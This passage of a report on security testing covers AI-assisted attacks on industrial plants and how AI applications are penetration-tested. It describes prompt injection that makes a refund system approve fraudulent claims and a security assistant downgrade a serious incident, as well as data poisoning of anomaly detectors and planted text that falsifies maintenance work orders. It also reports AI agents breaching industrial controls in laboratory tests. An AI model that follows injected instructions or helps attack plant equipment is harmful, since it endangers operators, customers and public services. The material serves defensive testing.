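More recently, in January 2026, attackers compromised the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but apparently did not reach the plant. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, citing an investigation by Dragos, reports that the attackers used commercial AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, to plan the work, write scripts, map the internal systems and identify the OT. Dragos concluded that AI can help attackers recognise industrial systems faster even when they have no deep knowledge of them. A tester starting from the same office computers could probably have made the same map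 first and shown the utility which industrial systems were visible from there, though this is also an inference.

The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026) reports that, according to Forescout, the attackers who hit American water utilities in 2026 could have caused the known effects without exploiting a vulnerability, because the controllers were already reachable online. Forescout found 22 exposed controllers from one manufacturer in the affected cities, 19 of them on the same mobile carrier, but could not confirm that attackers had compromised any of the 22. A boundary test that started in the office would probably have missed this path because the traffic never goes through the office, so boundary tests should cover every way into the plant.

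### AI agents in the laboratory

In October 2026, Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, published the results of tests in which AI agents attacked industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The agents met every objective in all eight scenarios, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised device at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

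The 16-minute figure is easy to misquote. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes manipulating equipment in that time, whereas Townsend gives it only for reaching the control network. The figure also excludes the time an attacker would need to compromise the first device. The result depends heavily on how strict the laboratory's firewall rules were and whether anyone was trying to stop the agents, so it is not a reliable forecast for a real plant. The agents succeeded in all eight attempts, so they were reliable in that laboratory.

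Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat of AI attacks. According to the business news site ExecutiveBiz, it released another report on AI attackers alongside a new product, Vellox Labs Guile, which plants false signals on a network to lure an attacker's AI away from real systems. Booz Allen also wants enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for such attacks, and those deadlines would presumably bring work to firms like it. These interests don't make the result wrong, but they give the company little reason to build a laboratory that its agents can't beat.

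A test by Forescout, reported in September 2026, covered a later stage of an attack. The company's researchers had already written an exploit for a known flaw in one WAGO PLC. They wanted to know whether Claude could adapt it to a different WAGO model without the source code or a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. Claude did so in 8 hours and 32 minutes, with $535.74 in fees for using Claude, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

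The researchers had to give the model a lot of help, steering it away from dead ends and false leads. The $536 therefore excludes the largest expense, which was more than a working day of labor from people who already knew how to attack these devices. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, connects the work to water utilities because they use PLCs that attackers could target in this way, though the test took place on a bench, not in a waterworks. Paganini (2026), in *$536 and 8 Hours*, adds that AI-generated code accidentally destroyed a PLC later in the project. That is a strong reason to keep such tools away from a live plant, even when the owner's own testers run them.

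### Does unfamiliar equipment protect itself?

Plant owners have long taken some comfort from the belief that few attackers understand their equipment. A criminal skilled at breaking into office networks may never have worked with an industrial protocol such as Modbus. This belief was reasonable when attackers had to learn each device from its manual, and owners could combine it with the older approach of keeping the plant isolated. In *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, an article in Booz Allen's own magazine, Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) call isolation the primary security model of past decades and argue for replacing it with zero trust, in which a system checks every user and device, even those already inside the network.

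Recent evidence weakens the belief considerably. In Monterrey, AI helped real attackers identify industrial systems. In Booz Allen's laboratory, agents navigated systems they had not seen before, and in Forescout's, a model adapted an exploit from a familiar device to an unfamiliar one. The Forescout result is the least alarming, because the researchers were experts and started with a working exploit. But AI is likely to need less human help as models improve, and a PLC bought this year may still be running in 2046.

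Some of the protection probably remains, because attackers who want a particular physical effect still have to learn the process. The attack generator that Abbas and colleagues built did far worse without that knowledge. But attackers can get much of it from stolen project files or the historian's records. Those who only want to cause trouble can do without it, given that Forescout's researchers destroyed their PLC by accident.

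An attacker's speed may matter as much as its knowledge. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026*, written with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, draws on data from more than 61,000 firewalls in OT environments and 20 years of incidents. It concludes that threats appear and persist well before attackers reach the OT, which gives defenders time to act. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells firewalls, but the conclusion is plausible for human attackers who had to study what they found. An AI agent that moves from the office network to the industrial network in minutes would leave defenders much less time. Only 27% of the incidents in the 2025 SANS survey were detected within six hours.

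Testers should report an open path to a PLC as a serious finding, even if the PLC is an obscure model whose manual is out of print. A waterworks can control what attackers can reach, but it has little control over how quickly they learn to use unfamiliar equipment.

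## Testing systems that contain machine-learning models

An attacker must reach a PLC to change its set point, so a waterworks can protect the PLC by closing off the routes to it. This doesn't work against a contractor's doctored pump manual, because the manual reaches the AI maintenance assistant through uploads and searches that the staff need.

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit software security foundation, separates the kinds of testing that a system containing a machine-learning model needs. A conventional penetration test covers the software around the model. Performance validation compares the model's outputs with expected ones, which can reveal tampering with the model. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model's behaviour. A conventional testing programme usually includes only the penetration test.

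### What an ordinary application test finds

Most of an AI application is ordinary software, and an ordinary tester can find plenty wrong with it.

| Part of the assistant | What an ordinary test finds | What it does not look for |
|---|---|---|
| Login, chat page and web services | Exposed interfaces, vulnerable libraries, users who can read each other's records | Text that changes the model's behaviour |
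| Document collection | Open storage, flaws in the software that reads PDFs | Planted documents that mislead the model |
| Model | Unprotected model files and access keys | Altered inputs, poisoned training data, copying through repeated questions |
| Tools | Accounts with excess permissions | Permitted tools used for the wrong purpose |
| Answers | Harmful web code that a user typed | Harmful web code that the model wrote |

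Testers can easily miss some flaws in the document collection, even though finding them takes no knowledge of AI. To search quickly, the system usually copies the documents into an index. The copy may not keep the originals' permissions, so an apprentice who can't open a personnel folder might still get passages from it through the assistant. OWASP recommends querying the index directly with different users' credentials. If a query returns a passage that the user isn't allowed to see, the testers have found a flaw, even if the model leaves the passage out of its answer. Any competent web tester could run this test, but only if they know that the index exists.

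Testers should also delete a document and check that it disappears from the index. Many indexes store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An attacker who steals a copy of the index may be able to reconstruct the text from these numbers, so the index needs as much protection as the documents.

To test tools, OWASP suggests sending requests directly to the service that carries them out, bypassing the model. If the assistant's instructions forbid it to close a work order without a supervisor's approval, but the work-order system accepts unapproved closures, the rule depends entirely on the prompt, which an attacker may be able to override.

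### How attacks on models work

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. The change can be too small for a person to notice because the model adds up a very large number of tiny effects. For example, a simple model that checks photos of identity cards might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +1 or −1, add up the results and reject the card if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 255. An attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by one step and brightens the others by one step. This lowers the total by up to 10,000, so a forged card that scored 8,000 can now pass, although the photo looks the same. Modern image models are far more complicated but have a similar weakness. Researchers have studied it for over a decade with little progress, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes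 and colleagues, 2025).

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. An attacker who can change the training examples might add photos of forged cards with a small blue dot and label them as genuine. The model learns that the dot means "genuine" but still rejects other forgeries. Performance validation will not reveal this unless the test photos happen to include the dot. A tester who has only the finished model would also have to try the dot by chance, so it is usually more productive to check who could have changed the training data and whether anyone would have noticed.

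Poisoning a document collection is easier than poisoning training data because the attacker doesn't need access to the training process. OWASP suggests adding test documents by whatever means a real attacker would have, such as a wiki edit or an upload to a shared drive, and checking whether the system's answers change.

An attacker might steal a model by copying its files from a badly protected server, and a conventional test could well catch that weakness. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model without breaking in, by sending many inputs through the normal interface, recording the outputs and training a second model to give the same answers. The attacker can then practise evasion attacks on the copy without anyone noticing. Each input to the original model looks like ordinary use, so the tester should check whether the owner limits or notices an unusual number of them.

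Prompt injection can come directly from the person typing, or indirectly from a document, web page or image that the system reads. Some systems have a filter meant to catch hostile text before it reaches the model. Kroll, a firm that sells these tests, describes in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) an online pharmacy's chatbot that had such a filter and used drug fact sheets to answer questions. Kroll's testers got past the filter and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs.

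A list of known attacks is only a starting point. NVISO describes a team that tested its chatbot against known attacks, but two days after launch a user found a variation that worked. OWASP recommends tailoring the attacks to the system and testing long conversations separately, because a model that refuses a hostile request in one message may comply after ten. For indirect injection, it suggests putting the test document through the system's real upload process and confirming that the search returns it before judging the model's response. If the model never received the document, a harmless answer is not evidence that it resists attack.

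Prompt injection does more damage when the model has tools. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing its authority. Kroll tested a retailer's AI system that checked customers' receipts, issued refunds and sent doubtful cases to staff. The testers added text to the image of a receipt, and the system approved the refund immediately. The system had permission to approve refunds, so the testers didn't need to steal an employee's password.

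The model's output can also carry an attack into other software. In a health insurance app, Kroll's testers could make the AI generate a guidance document containing malicious code that might steal health data. Web testers routinely look for this type of flaw in text that users type but may not think to look for it in text that a model generates.

The main public catalogue of such attacks is MITRE ATLAS, the AI counterpart of ATT&CK. EC-Council, a training organisation, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies in it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue is now updated monthly and has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Its maintainers have also developed scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. A client can use ATLAS to ask which techniques a testing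 firm will try, but someone still has to decide what counts as a successful attack, because a technique can work in a test without causing any harm.

### Penetration without a break-in

Kroll's testers did not take over an account or a server at the retailer, so under a narrow definition they had not penetrated anything. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue for a wider definition, under which an attacker has penetrated an AI system after finding a realistic way to make its AI-governed behaviour defeat an operational objective. An operational objective is an outcome the system is supposed to preserve, such as paying only genuine refunds. AI-governed behaviour includes recommendations, summaries and tool use as well as the model's direct answers. The testers must also state their threat model, which is the access and abilities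 they assume the attacker has.

Their main example is an AI assistant for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intruders. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats, recommends a severity rating for each incident and suggests a response. It can't take destructive action without human approval, but it strongly influences which incidents the analysts look at first.

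In the example, the attacker has no login, can't see the assistant's instructions and can't change the model. But an intruder inevitably leaves text for the security team to examine, such as file names, email headers and web addresses. The attacker hides instructions in this text or on a linked web page, telling automated systems to treat the alerts as false alarms. While investigating the intrusion, the assistant reads and follows these instructions and marks a serious incident as minor. An analyst may then respond too late.

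The objective is that nobody downgrades, closes or fails to escalate a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. Before the test, the testers write down which behaviours count as failures:

- The assistant rates the incident below the level that requires escalation.
- It leaves relevant signs of the intrusion out of the summary.
- It recommends closing the incident despite evidence of an intrusion.
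- It recommends or starts a response that does not escalate the incident when the rules require escalation.
- It presents the attacker's text as reliable evidence that the incident is minor.

The testers first run the alert without the hidden text to confirm that the assistant handles it correctly. They then add the text and repeat the test several times, recording the model version, settings, retrieved documents and any tool use. The report must explain how a realistic attacker could insert the text, what the assistant did as a result and which objective it violated, because "the model was fooled" is too vague for a finding.

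Allahbakhsh and colleagues grade the results as follows:

| Result | What the testers established |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A realistic attack makes the system violate an objective |
| Conditional penetration | The attack works only with certain settings, permissions or documents |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The attack changes the system's behaviour but does not violate an objective |
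| Non-security model failure | The system makes a mistake, but the testers have found no realistic attack that causes it |
| No observed penetration | None of the attacks they tried succeeded |

This is more useful to a client than a list of strange answers from a chatbot, because it distinguishes an attack that hides an intrusion from one that only makes the assistant give rude answers. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often such an attack would work.

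### Who decides what the system is for?

The wider definition is similar to what web testers already use when they report flaws in business logic, in which someone uses an application's normal functions to break the owner's rules. At BreachLock, a testing firm, insecure design and business logic flaws rose from 8% to 16% of web application findings in a year, according to *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks* (Lagonsin, 2026). Its testers bypassed approval steps and exploited the timing of requests at online checkouts, and did not need to take over a server to demonstrate these flaws.

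People may disagree about the purpose of an AI assistant, whereas the rules of a checkout are fairly easy to state. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the objectives settled before testing but give no rule for who should decide them. They admit that the objectives are "partly normative", meaning that they depend on people's values as well as on facts. At the waterworks, the maintenance manager may want fewer unnecessary inspections, while the safety engineer wants to be sure that no pump misses an inspection it needs. The supplier might say that the assistant only helps staff to find information, in which case hardly any wrong answer would count as a failure.

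A client who sets the objectives alone can narrow them, perhaps unintentionally, until the report looks good. Kroll tested a telephone assistant that asked callers about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. Kroll saw that prompt injection might let an attacker read the transactions and take over an account, but the design was within the client's risk tolerance. The customers whose accounts were at risk presumably had no say. The people responsible for protecting those who would suffer the loss should help set the objectives, including the safety engineer at the waterworks. Testers should also be free to report serious harm outside the objectives.

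Even carefully written objectives and failure criteria may not match. In the security assistant example, leaving a sign of intrusion out of the summary counts as a failure. But if the assistant leaves it out and still escalates the incident, and an analyst deals with it properly, the assistant has met the stated objective. The result then looks like behavioural susceptibility, but under the failure criteria it would be a confirmed penetration. The client could fix this by adding an accurate summary to the objectives before the test, which is much easier than arguing about the result afterwards.

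It can also be hard to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. If the assistant sometimes marks serious incidents as minor without any hidden text, a few wrong ratings with the text prove little, so testers need to repeat the clean version as often as the hostile one. An intruder who discovers that the assistant always misunderstands a certain kind of log entry can deliberately produce such entries. The category of non-security failure is therefore useful for sorting findings, but it shouldn't be a reason to ignore them, because an attacker may later exploit a fault that testers placed there.

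Taken literally, the definition is also too narrow in one respect. If an attacker steals the assistant's maintenance records from an unprotected server, the penetration has succeeded without involving the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call conventional penetration a special case of their definition, but this theft doesn't fit because the definition requires behaviour shaped by a model. They clearly intend to keep conventional testing, so a client should add their definition to the usual one instead of replacing it.

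### What Microsoft's testers found

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team looked for both conventional flaws and bad behaviour. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

One of their five case studies involved no attack on a model. A video application that used generative AI had an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. The testers found that a specially made video file could cause the server to request information from internal systems that outsiders couldn't reach. Web testers have known about this type of flaw, called server-side request forgery, for years. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A good application test could have found the flaw, but testing only with hostile prompts would have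 missed it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study which found that someone watching encrypted traffic from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot could work out much of the text of a reply from the lengths of the small pieces in which it arrived. The model was working correctly, so the fix was to change how the service sent its replies.

Other attacks combined conventional and AI techniques. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with relatively little training data to find the names of a system's internal functions. They then used indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that ran those functions. Finally, they executed the script to extract private data. A tester who knew only about models or only about networks would probably have struggled with this attack.

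Much academic research on attacking models uses mathematical methods that need full access to the model. The Microsoft team found that simple methods often worked just as well. One model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the same requests in a picture. Kroll's attack on the refund system used a similar method more than a year later.

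These cases show that both kinds of flaw occur in real products, but not how common either is, because Bullwinkel and colleagues give no count of flaws by type. They sensibly advise test designers to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given. The tester can then ask what the worst output would do.

Much has changed since October 2024, especially for agents. Microsoft's account already mentioned agents with access to tools, but OWASP now recommends testing an agent's model, tools, infrastructure and communication with other agents. A hostile instruction may pass from one agent to another or stay in an agent's memory until a later session. OWASP also suggests testing whether urgent or repeated approval requests can wear down the person meant to check the agent's actions. MITRE (2026) studied attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source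 agent that can work without continuous human oversight, and looked for the techniques attackers most depend on. A defence against one of these techniques might stop several attacks.

Clients also have more guidance. In November 2025, OWASP released the first full version of its *AI Testing Guide*, which covers applications, models, data and infrastructure (Srivastava, *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*). OWASP still lists the guide as an incubator project, so clients should not treat it as a settled standard. OWASP has also published version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard.

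Bullwinkel and colleagues expected that prompt injection would eventually become like the buffer overflow, a once widespread software flaw that developers now largely contain but have not eliminated. This may still happen, but prompt injection was the most common type of AI flaw in two testing firms' 2026 figures.

### Is AI red teaming a separate discipline?

Microsoft's team combined AI testing with conventional security testing, but researchers in the two fields have mostly worked separately. Sinha and colleagues used an earlier review to compare 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams with 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper reported the initial planning, network scanning or exploitation of ordinary software that are routine in cyber red teaming.

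Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They argue that attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, so testing only the model or only the surrounding software fails to imitate them. AI testers would gain formal rules of engagement, more realistic simulated attackers and an established process for reporting flaws to suppliers, while cyber testers would gain colleagues who understand how models fail.

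Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view that AI systems differ so much from ordinary software that they need their own discipline. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties with different rules. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast.

One reason to keep the fields apart is that many AI flaws have no complete fix, whereas a programmer can often repair ordinary software with a small change. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has dealt with unfixable flaws before, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors. They suggest treating an unfixable weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate flaw. This would work well for the waterworks, which can't eliminate prompt injection but can stop a pump manual from causing the assistant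 to close a work order.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that AI testers concentrate too much on models and should learn from cybersecurity. But they see red teaming as much broader than penetration testing. Their red team would start before anyone built the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI and who might suffer if the system worked as planned. It would include lawyers, ethicists and people who know the setting where the system will operate.

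This broader approach can find harms that occur without an attacker. Microsoft's team tested how a chatbot responded to people in emotional distress, and consulted experts in psychology and medicine about how to judge the answers. It also asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, and labelled the results from 50 runs of each prompt to look for bias. A system that fails either test may do harm, but the failure is not penetration under the definition proposed by Allahbakhsh and colleagues, because nobody attacked the system.

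The comparison of papers is weak evidence of what testers do, because researchers tend to publish new methods rather than the routine planning and scanning that come before them. Microsoft's team was also already combining both kinds of work. Attackers' behaviour provides a much stronger argument. An attacker would exploit FFmpeg in one product and use a doctored receipt in another, so a security test should cover both, ideally with one team and one scope.

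Testing for harm to ordinary users requires different expertise and often a separate exercise. The waterworks' maintenance assistant may not need one, but a public chatbot that talks to customers who can't pay their water bills probably does. The client should state which harms each exercise covers, since the label "AI red teaming" alone doesn't make this clear.

### What commercial tests report

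Several firms published figures on AI flaws in 2026, and all of them sell security testing or related services. Cobalt's data appear in Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which describes its analysis as independent but names Cobalt as its partner. CyberCX (2026), an Australian security company owned by Accenture, and BreachLock each used their own tests. HackerOne (2026) runs bug bounties and sells AI red teaming.

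| Seller | Data on all kinds of system | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, analysed by Cyentia Institute | More than 16,500 tests over five years | 32% of findings were high risk, against 12% across all tests |
| CyberCX | More than 7,500 engagements over three years | Half of AI application tests had a severe finding, almost double the rate for web applications |
| BreachLock, reported by Lagonsin | 4,970 tests | Every AI application had a flaw of a type on OWASP's list for language models; 28% had prompt injection |
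| HackerOne | 92,194 valid reports | Valid AI reports rose by 222% in two years |

The large totals cover every kind of system, so they give little idea of how many AI applications each firm tested. For comparison, Kroll completed over 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025. Clients may also be more likely to pay for a test when an application is new or already worries them, which would make AI look worse than it is. But Cobalt and CyberCX used different measures and both found clearly more serious problems in AI, so the difference is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

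In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection made up 37.6% of AI findings, and Cobalt rated about a third of those as severe. Insecure handling of the model's output accounted for 10.2% and disclosure of sensitive information for 6.2%. Excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) accounted for only 4%, but Cobalt rated 37.5% of those findings as severe. Insecure plugins and model theft had the highest share of severe findings, at 50%, but they made up just 0.5% of AI findings, so that share may represent very few cases.

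These categories make up less than 60% of the AI findings. Many of the rest may be conventional flaws, which would fit Cobalt's view that AI adds new weaknesses to an application without removing the old ones.

Cobalt's 37.6% is a share of findings, while BreachLock's 28% is a share of applications, so comparing them doesn't show whose clients were more vulnerable. The 28% is surprisingly low for an attack that, according to NVISO, OpenAI's security chief considers unlikely ever to be fully solved. BreachLock's testers may have counted an injection only if it had a harmful effect, or may have missed some. A buyer comparing firms should ask each one what it counts as a successful injection.

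Organisations seem to find AI flaws difficult to fix. In Cobalt's data, they had fixed 38.4% of high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. A typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings overall. The AI rate leaves about 1.6 high-risk flaws unfixed for every one fixed, not two as Cobalt claims. The median time to fix a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt attributes this to teams taking on harder problems, which is plausible because they were also fixing a larger share.

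According to HackerOne, valid AI reports rose by 210% in 2025, while the number of customer programmes with AI in scope rose by 270%, to 1,121. The increase in reports looks less alarming given that the average number per programme fell by about 16%. Prompt injection reports, however, rose by 540%, or about 73% per programme.

The 2026 figure of 222% covers two years. If HackerOne counted the same way both times, nearly all of the growth came in the first year, and valid AI reports rose by only about 4% in the second. The periods or definitions may differ. Either way, the figures do not show that the average AI system is becoming less secure.

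## Testing AI that advises or controls industrial equipment

When Kroll's testers fooled a retailer's refund system, the retailer stood to lose money. A model that helps run a plant can also damage machinery or leave a district without water. Testers need to understand both the model and the plant. If a client buys an AI test and an OT test separately, nobody may test how the model affects the plant.

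### Where plants use AI

Most plant models use measurements to predict or recommend something. A fault-prediction model might use a pump's vibration and temperature to estimate when the pump will fail. An anomaly detector learns normal operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. An optimisation model recommends settings, such as the cheapest hours to run a pump. Many of these models use data from the historian, but CISA notes that some modern PLCs run small models themselves.

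*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that the equipment maker GE Vernova built for operators at two gas power plants. Site policies kept operating data inside the plants, so the model had to run on the limited computers there. Fixed software looks up the relevant control logic, and the language model mainly explains what the software found.

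Some agents can also change settings. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes one that may adjust set points on a commercial air-drying system, and *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes one that runs a coating machine. Both are research projects, and neither shows how common such agents are in working plants.

Surveys suggest that industrial AI in general is common, though their sponsors all sell technology to the companies surveyed. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), produced with the research firm Sapio, draws on responses from over 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries. It covers only companies with annual revenues over $100 million, which leaves out most small utilities. According to RCR Wireless (2026), a trade news site, 61% of the organisations ran AI in live operations, but only 20% considered their use mature. Sapio also surveyed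 2,000 business and technology leaders for Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has...*, and 70% said AI was in use in operational environments.

Neither percentage shows what the AI did, so a camera that counts boxes on a conveyor belt could qualify. Survey figures can also include respondents who are only considering AI. A third survey, Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions.

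### From a false reading to an operator's decision

The invented water utility's pump model uses past levels stored in the historian. Suppose one of the utility's reservoirs overflows at 4 metres and holds 3.6 metres of water in the evening. An attacker makes the level gauge report 3.0 metres, and the historian stores the false reading. The model's target is 3.8 metres by morning, so it recommends pumping enough water to raise the level by 0.8 metres. The operator checks the screen, which also shows 3.0 metres, and accepts the recommendation. That much water would raise the true level to 4.4 metres, so the reservoir would overflow.

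*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a similar risk at SWaT, a water treatment plant built for research, where a falsely low water-level reading could start a pump and overflow a tank.

An office test would stop long before the gauge. The OT and AI tests would each cover part of the path:

| Step | OT test | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge reports a false level | Checks on a spare gauge whether someone could falsify it | Out of scope |
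| The historian stores it | Shows that an intruder could write to the historian, then stops | Starts from a file of exported readings |
| The model recommends too much pumping | Attacks the model's server, but not the model | Shows that false readings change the recommendation, then stops |
| The operator accepts | Not tested | Not tested |
| The reservoir overflows | Not tested by this route | Out of scope |

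AI testers usually work without access to the plant, so they can miss dangerous advice. A recommendation to pump 0.8 metres of water looks reasonable in a file of numbers, and only someone who knows the reservoir can tell when it is dangerous. An OT tester does have access to the plant, but will probably treat the model as ordinary software and check its server for weak passwords and missing patches. Those checks don't cover false readings, which can lead even a fully patched model to give bad advice.

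The result can also depend on which copy of the data the attacker alters. If the attacker alters only the historian's copy, the operator's screen still shows 3.6 metres, and a careful operator may notice that the recommendation makes no sense. Testers therefore need to know where the model and the operator each get their information. In many organisations nobody knows both, since only 16% of respondents to Claroty's survey said they had fully integrated IT and operational security.

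According to the abstract of a conference session described by SANS, industrial environments are being compromised by engineers, analysts and vendors who use AI without controls, not by deployed models. That may well be true at present, but the abstract relies on one case and gives no figures. It is a good reason to look for unapproved tools first, but it does little to justify leaving a model that advises on pumping untested.

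### Attacks on models that monitor equipment

An attacker may be able to spoil an anomaly detector before it is used by tampering with the data it learns from. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on SWaT's records of normal operation. They assumed an attacker could add records of attacks to this training data, for example through the historian's archive, but could not alter the trained detector. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

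The detector with the best score on clean data, a neural network that processes sequences of readings, fell from 0.881 to 0.440 after the attacker added attack records equal to 1% of the normal data. Three other strong detectors fell even further. Four simpler ones lost less than 0.07 in every condition, even when the attacker added 10%. A buyer who compared the products on clean data would have picked one of the most vulnerable to this attack. But resistance to the attack doesn't make a detector good, since one of the four simpler detectors lost nothing but had missed 42% of the attack records to begin with.

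These results come from one plant, and a real attacker may not have recordings of the attack they plan. Still, few owners would notice if 1% of their archive were wrong. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that an attacker can also make a controller destabilise equipment by altering the data engineers use to design it, even without knowing the design method.

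### Attacks on maintenance agents

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) attacked a prototype maintenance agent with false sensor readings and false text, using simulated jet-engine data from NASA. One model predicts how many more cycles an engine will last. A language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the prediction and passages from manuals, then decides how urgently the engine needs maintenance. The attacker could add text to the manuals or make small changes to the sensor readings, but could not alter either model. When only a defensive prompt protected the agent, the false text succeeded in 29% of cases and the false readings in 54%.

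Arunkumar and colleagues then added two fixed checks. A history check compares each prediction with the engine's recent history, since a worn engine's remaining life cannot go up. A decision check rejects any urgency level that doesn't follow from the prediction. With both in place, false text never changed the urgency, and false readings succeeded in 12% of cases. False text could still corrupt other parts of a work order, such as the part number.

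The decision check alone greatly raised the sensor attack's success rate, to 88%. The agent had sometimes responded to a false prediction by asking for an inspection, and the check overrode those requests. Testing each protection separately could easily miss this effect.

The researchers also compared defences against the false readings. The table shows how often an attack made a healthy engine appear to need urgent maintenance, first when the attacker used one fixed set of changes and then when the attacker knew the defence and adapted to it.

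| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Not applicable |
| Predictor trained on attacks | 4% | 49% |
| Statistical detector of unusual readings | 0% | 50% |
| History check | 1% | 5% |

A tester who tried only the fixed attack would have called the statistical detector perfect. The history check is harder to evade because an attacker must keep the prediction close to what the engine could physically do.

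The success of text attacks depends heavily on which language model is used. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) planted instructions in industrial documents and in prompts, and 65.1% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. Instructions to falsify facts in maintenance work orders succeeded 97% of the time. Across all tasks, the average success rate was 10.7% against Claude Sonnet but between 84% and 90% against three small open models. This is a problem for plant owners who must keep data on site and have little computing power, because they may have to use a small model. Fu and Gabriel's design, which gives the language model very little to do, is probably the safer way to use one.

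### Attacks on a simulated control room

An agent that runs equipment gives an attacker a more direct way to cause harm. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room with five AI operators, all running on the same language model. The attacker can send the operators messages, for example while posing as a manager or a supplier, but has no direct access to the plant or its software. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions.

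Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded against each model. No attack succeeded against all four, but 50 succeeded against at least one. Testers can therefore learn little about a replacement model from its predecessor's results, even if the two have similar overall scores.

Recorded attacks also gave a misleading ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate in the replay, at 8.7%, compared with 11.4% for GPT-5.4 mini. In a larger experiment, where the attacker adapted its messages as the session went on, Claude failed in 37.5% of sessions and GPT in 23.7%. The two experiments used different sets of attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are another reason to distrust a test that only replays a fixed list.

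One of the five AI operators was a safety adviser. With the other protections on and the plant running normally, adding the adviser cut GPT's failure rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. The Claude adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser vetoed. Each model was tested in 72 sessions per setting on a simplified text simulation of a plant, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere. Still, an owner shouldn't count a second language model as a safeguard without testing that model in that role.

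### What CISA and its partners recommend

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partners recommends a sensible order for testing AI in a plant. Owners should begin on test equipment that roughly imitates the plant, so they can repeat tests quickly. They can then move to more realistic systems, including "hardware in the loop", in which a real controller runs a simulated process. The AI should go into the live plant for more tests only after sufficient testing on these systems. The agencies also want owners to check whether the AI responds too slowly or works badly with existing equipment.

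The guidance covers attacks in much less detail. It recommends regular offensive security assessments or AI red teaming, but only in one line of an example about monitoring a maintenance model. It does not specify a method, an interval or a standard for passing. It also advises security teams to use MITRE's ATLAS alongside ATT&CK. These catalogues help testers choose attacks, but they do not include the physical limits of a particular site, such as the maximum safe water level in a reservoir.

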